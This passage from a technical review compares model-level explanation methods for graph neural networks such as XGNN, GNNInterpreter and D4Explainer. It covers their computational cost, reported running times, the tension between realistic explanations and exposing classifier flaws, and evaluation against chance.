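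Authors also tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Wang and Shen tuned GNNInterpreter for every class but ran XGNN on MUTAG with its original settings, which Yuan's team had chosen for a different classifier. Yue and colleagues tried 1,000 settings for GNNInterpreter and still couldn't reproduce all of its published explanations, so even extensive tuning by other researchers may not match a method's original results.

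The original papers do not provide a comparison of all three systems, XGNN, GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer. The D4Explainer paper by Chen and colleagues cites GNNInterpreter but compares D4Explainer only with XGNN. The review by Chen and colleagues lists all three in its table of generative methods but tests only D4Explainer among them, and only on explanations of single predictions.

Das and Heindorf's evaluation of DiGNNExplainer, which also ran XGNN, GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer, is the closest thing to a common test. It doesn't settle how the methods rank either, because DiGNNExplainer sometimes explained a different classifier than the other methods did, and there was almost nothing to explain in some of the other classifiers. Its measurements of structure on MUTAG are more useful. D4Explainer's graphs were further from real molecules than GNNInterpreter's in the number of neighbours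 per node but much closer in clustering, so training a denoiser on the data evidently doesn't guarantee more realistic graphs in every respect.

### How the cost grows

Wang and Shen compare XGNN and GNNInterpreter in big-O notation, which describes how running time grows with the size of the problem and leaves out constant factors. Chen and colleagues give the cost of D4Explainer's denoiser in the same form. The last column assumes a sparse graph, such as a molecule, in which doubling the number of nodes also doubles the number of edges.

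| Task | Cost | Symbols | Effect of doubling the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN, training for one class | $O(TRM^3)$ | $T$ training episodes, $R$ rollouts per step, at most $M$ edges | 8 times |
| GNNInterpreter, one search | $O(TKN^2)$ | $T$ iterations, $K$ graphs drawn per iteration, at most $N$ nodes | 4 times |
| D4Explainer, one denoiser pass | $O(N^3)$ | $N$ nodes | 8 times |

XGNN builds a graph in up to $M$ steps. At each step it completes the graph $R$ times. Each completion takes up to $M$ further steps, and each of these steps needs a pass through a GNN, which takes time proportional to $M$. Wang and Shen attribute this last factor of $M$ to the classifier. In XGNN's own algorithm the classifier scores only the finished graph, but the generator is also a GNN and runs at every step, so the total is the same.

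GNNInterpreter has an edge probability for every pair of nodes and passes messages between every pair, so sampling and scoring an $N$-node graph takes about $N^2$ operations. D4Explainer's denoiser also works on pairs, but for each pair it sums a term for every other node, so it takes about $N^3$ operations.

XGNN's computation grows much faster with graph size if the graph is dense. Ten nodes all joined to each other have 45 edges and 20 have 190, so doubling the nodes multiplies $M$ by 4.2 and XGNN's computation by about 75. GNNInterpreter's computation still rises only fourfold, because it processes every possible edge even when the graph is sparse.

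Memory can become the limit before running time does, because the denoiser stores a vector for every pair of nodes in every layer. With 10,000 nodes and 64 numbers per pair, a single layer would take about 26 GB at the usual four bytes per number.

These formulas are a poor guide to which method is faster on small graphs, and most explanations are small graphs. Wang and Shen treat $R$ and $K$ as constants, drop $T$ from both expressions, and conclude from $M^3$ and $N^2$ that GNNInterpreter needs less computation. But XGNN's training episodes are not equivalent to GNNInterpreter's iterations, and the two methods may need different numbers of them. GNNInterpreter takes 500 iterations just to raise its edge budget to full weight.

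### Running times and what they leave out

Wang and Shen timed XGNN and GNNInterpreter on one core of an Intel Core i9 processor. On MUTAG, averaged over 100 trained models, XGNN took 128 seconds per class and GNNInterpreter took 12. On Is_Acyclic, XGNN took 45 seconds and GNNInterpreter took 20, but XGNN never got past two nodes, so its 45 seconds were spent on a failed search. Das and Heindorf, who used a graphics card, also found GNNInterpreter faster on DBLP, IMDB, MUTAG and Tree-Cycle, by factors of 1.6 to 14. GNNInterpreter seems to be faster, though often by much less than the tenfold difference Wang and Shen found on MUTAG.

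GNNInterpreter's times ranged from 12 seconds on MUTAG to 83 seconds on Motif. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so most of this difference must come from the number of iterations or the size limit on the explanation.

A failed run takes as long as a successful one. In Vasilcoiu's replication, 6% of the runs for four fully connected nodes gave a good result. At 83 seconds per run, a user would need about 23 minutes on average to get one good explanation. The average would be a little over three minutes for House, where 41% of runs succeeded, and 24 seconds for Star, where all runs succeeded.

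Tuning takes longer still. A thousand runs at 12 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes. If Yue and colleagues tried their 1,000 settings separately for each of their 13 classes, and the runs took as long as Wang and Shen reported, the total would be 166 hours, or almost seven days on one core. The real total could be much lower, since the replication's runs on MUTAG averaged under a second. A user with several machines can also shorten the wait by running the settings in parallel.

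Human time is harder to reduce. Yue and colleagues chose which explanations to display using "observation and prior knowledge of the datasets". Looking at 1,000 graphs for ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. GIN-Graph needs less human work because Yue and colleagues changed only four settings between datasets: the maximum number of nodes, the weight of the classification loss, the learning rate and the batch size. They report no running times for GIN-Graph, so the paper doesn't show whether training uses up the time saved on tuning.

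D4Explainer does most of its computation during training. Chen and colleagues trained each denoiser for 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training data. For Mutagenicity, they used batches of two graphs, so the denoiser's weights were updated about 3.3 million times if they trained on all 4,337 molecules. For BA-3Motif, with batches of 32, the weights were updated about 141,000 times. After training, generating an explanation with 50 rounds of 20 candidates takes 50 denoiser passes and 1,000 classifier calls.

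The D4Explainer paper doesn't report how long a model-level explanation takes. Its published figure of 0.03 seconds on Mutagenicity is for a counterfactual explanation of one molecule, which needs no repeated rounds, and excludes training. Fifty passes at that speed would take 1.5 seconds, not counting the classifier calls.

The review by Chen and colleagues reports a training time of 253 seconds on one graphics card for a version of D4Explainer that explains single predictions, using a dataset the review calls "MUTAG". The original schedule can't have run in that time, because each of its 3.3 million updates would have had to take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Das and Heindorf's total of 658 seconds on MUTAG is a better estimate of how long the model-level method takes. On DBLP, their D4Explainer runs took nearly 11 hours, while GNNInterpreter took 79 seconds.

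Training a denoiser saves time overall only if the user wants enough explanations. Suppose D4Explainer's denoiser takes 600 seconds to train and two seconds per explanation, while GNNInterpreter needs no training and takes 12 seconds per explanation. D4Explainer then takes less total time after 60 explanations. A user with a single two-class classifier will probably never need that many, but comparing 30 such classifiers trained on the same molecules would require 60 explanations at one per class.

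### What realism can hide

Keeping explanations close to the data helps prevent meaningless graphs, but it can also hide a real flaw in the classifier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GNNInterpreter chooses between two graphs. One is an odd structure that the classifier misclassifies, with a class score of 12 and a similarity of 0.5 to the average embedding. The other is an ordinary member of the class, with a score of 8 and a similarity of 0.95. With the similarity weight $\mu$ at 1, the odd graph has the higher total, 12.5 against 8.95. At $\mu=10$, the ordinary graph has the higher total, 17.5 against 17, and the reader doesn't learn that the classifier responds more strongly to the odd one.

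The House-X explanation that led Wang and Shen to a real flaw came from a search with a weak pull ($\mu=1$). They don't report whether the explanation would still have differed from the motif at $\mu=10$.

Some constraints hide more of a classifier's flaws than others. A valency rule removes only molecules that can't exist, which no user will ever submit. A learned constraint also suppresses molecules that can exist but are rare in the training data, and a classifier is more likely to get these wrong than familiar ones. An explicit rule is therefore better for finding flaws, as long as someone can write it. Critics of XGNN tend to overlook this advantage when they call its hand-written rules a burden.

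Part of the conflict is over what counts as an explanation. The shared objective is a high target-class probability, but Chen and colleagues add that the pattern should also recur in the graphs that the classifier assigns to the class. Under this stricter definition, a House-X near-miss that never occurs in the data is not an explanation, even if the classifier gives it a high target-class probability. Under the shared objective alone, it would count as one, as would many meaningless patterns.

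The review by Chen and colleagues describes all these methods with a single objective, which combines a term for the target class with an "information constraint" that keeps the explanation compact. For XGNN, GNNInterpreter and D4Explainer, it lists this constraint as a limit on size. Compactness is useful to a reader, but it doesn't make a graph valid. For example, a carbon atom bonded to five neighbours makes a graph of only six atoms, but carbon normally forms at most four bonds.

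Most of these systems have a setting that controls the balance between realism and classifier score, such as $\mu$ in GNNInterpreter, the number of candidates in D4Explainer and the weight of the classification loss in GIN-Graph. A user can run the search once with a strong realism constraint and once with a weak one, then compare the resulting graphs and their scores. If the scores are close, the stronger constraint has lowered the score only slightly. If the weakly constrained search scores far higher, the classifier responds to something that the realistic explanation leaves out, and a controlled test can show whether it matters on plausible inputs. For GNNInterpreter, the user should first check that the setting has an effect, since removing the similarity term changed the result for only one seed in 20 in Vasilcoiu's replication.

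### Scoring explanations against chance

Research on explaining single predictions has moved towards tests that don't need a known motif. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) compared eight instance-level methods on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. It included no model-level methods, but three of its measurements suggest how to evaluate the ones compared here.

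Their test of faithfulness, called pertinence, deletes edges in the order that an explanation ranks them and, separately, in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the model's output more than the random order does, so guessing should score about 0.5. Ties count as failures, so a score slightly below 0.5 doesn't prove that a method is worse than guessing. On node classification, GNNExplainer's edge rankings scored 0.54. A model-level counterpart could measure the share of random graphs of the same size that score lower than the explanation. Reporting it next to the target-class probability would take almost no extra computation.

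The second measurement is stability, which Nerini and colleagues obtain by explaining the same input repeatedly and comparing the results. Most of their methods are deterministic and score the maximum of 1.00. GNNInterpreter, a model-level search, succeeded with 100% of random seeds on one class and 6% on another, so its users have to measure stability for every class. Nerini and colleagues' advice that stability carries over from one dataset to another, because it depends mainly on the algorithm, therefore does not hold for model-level searches.

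They make at least 30 and at most 100 repeated runs, stopping once the average is precise enough. For a class like House, with a success rate of 41%, 30 runs would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and 100 runs about 10. Most model-level papers show only a few selected graphs, which can't establish a success rate.

They also record the time per explanation, and here the simplest methods did best. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, took around 0.01 to 0.03 seconds and matched or beat most of the methods designed for graphs. GraphMask, a graph-specific method, took several seconds and did worse. Simple methods may not do as well at model level, but these results strengthen the case for the missing baselines, such as the best of 2,000 random graphs for D4Explainer or the best real subgraph for DiGNNExplainer.

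The code for the framework is proprietary, though the paper prints pseudocode for each measurement, so other researchers can write their own version.

### Classifiers that explain themselves

All the systems so far explain an already trained classifier. In *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, He and Li (2026) train the classifier and its explanations together. Their model, GCSGNN, learns a few standard changes that turn members of an undesired class, such as mutagens, into members of the desired one, rather than showing what a class looks like.

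Each change is an edit to the graph embedding $h$:

$$\hat h=(I-MM^{\top})h+Ms$$

The matrix $M$ selects a few positions in the embedding $h$, and $s$ contains the new values for them. If $h$ is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and an edit puts 0.1 in the second position, the result is (0.2, 0.1, 0.4). A decoder turns the edited embedding into a graph, which the model classifies as a new input. The same edit applies to every graph in the class, which is why Zheng and colleagues call the explanation global.

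Zheng and colleagues measure the share of undesired graphs that at least one edit moves to the desired class. This share was 80% on AIDS, 94% on the molecule dataset BZR_MD and 99.84% on MUTAG. GCFExplainer, an earlier method that also looks for counterfactuals covering a whole class, reached 35% on MUTAG with smaller changes to the molecules. Zheng and colleagues call a changed graph "valid" when the model's label flips. They don't check valency, so a "valid" graph can still contain a carbon with five bonds.

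The 99.84% result on MUTAG is less impressive than it looks. The undesired class is the majority class, the mutagens, so a successful edit must change the label to "non-mutagenic", which Wang and Shen's classifier gave to most random graphs. If GCSGNN has the same default label, almost any large change will flip the label. Even GNNExplainer, which was not designed for this task, reached 88%. Replacing each mutagen with a random graph would show how much of the 99.84% comes from the default. The published percentages also fit a test on 124 of MUTAG's 125 mutagens, so the test probably included molecules from the training set.

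When Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier first and the edits afterwards, coverage fell further than in any of their other ablations. They take this as evidence that explanations are better when a model learns them along with its predictions. But joint training also rewards the classifier for assigning edited graphs to the desired class, so coverage may be higher because the classifier's predictions become easier to change. That kind of gain doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

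Zheng and colleagues' example with handwritten digits again shows the conflict between fidelity and validity. GCSGNN learned separate edits to turn wide, medium and narrow 0s into 1s, and each edit weakened the loop and left a vertical stroke. GNNExplainer also flipped the label, but it changed scattered pixels that looked like neither digit. Zheng and colleagues reasonably find the strokes more informative, though an attacker would find the scattered pixels more useful. Their paper doesn't compare GCSGNN with XGNN, GNNInterpreter or D4Explainer.

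### Choosing a method

For finding flaws, GNNInterpreter with a low similarity weight is the best choice if the user has the classifier's code and weights. It can place edges freely, it is fast enough to run from many seeds, and it has already exposed one confirmed weakness. If only the classifier's outputs are available, the user can run XGNN from several different starting nodes instead. Either method produces a hypothesis, which the user still has to test by building near-miss graphs and counting the classifier's errors on them.

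MAGE is the first method to try for chemists who want to interpret the explanation chemically, since all of its molecules passed the validity check and it keeps rings intact. However, its explanations contain only familiar fragments. Replacing the highlighted fragment in real molecules and scoring them again would show whether the classifier depends on it. PAGE suits datasets outside chemistry where a small pattern recurs with identical node features.

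Fewer of these systems are suitable for graphs with rich features. Only GNNInterpreter handles continuous features on both nodes and edges, and GIN-Graph handles several edge types. For graphs of authors, papers and conferences, DiGNNExplainer generates the different node types and their features directly, but this takes an hour or two.

D4Explainer makes the most sense for comparing many classifiers trained on the same data. The user should check that the graphs it generates are connected before interpreting them.

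For very small unlabelled graphs, none of these systems is necessary, because the user can simply score every possible graph.
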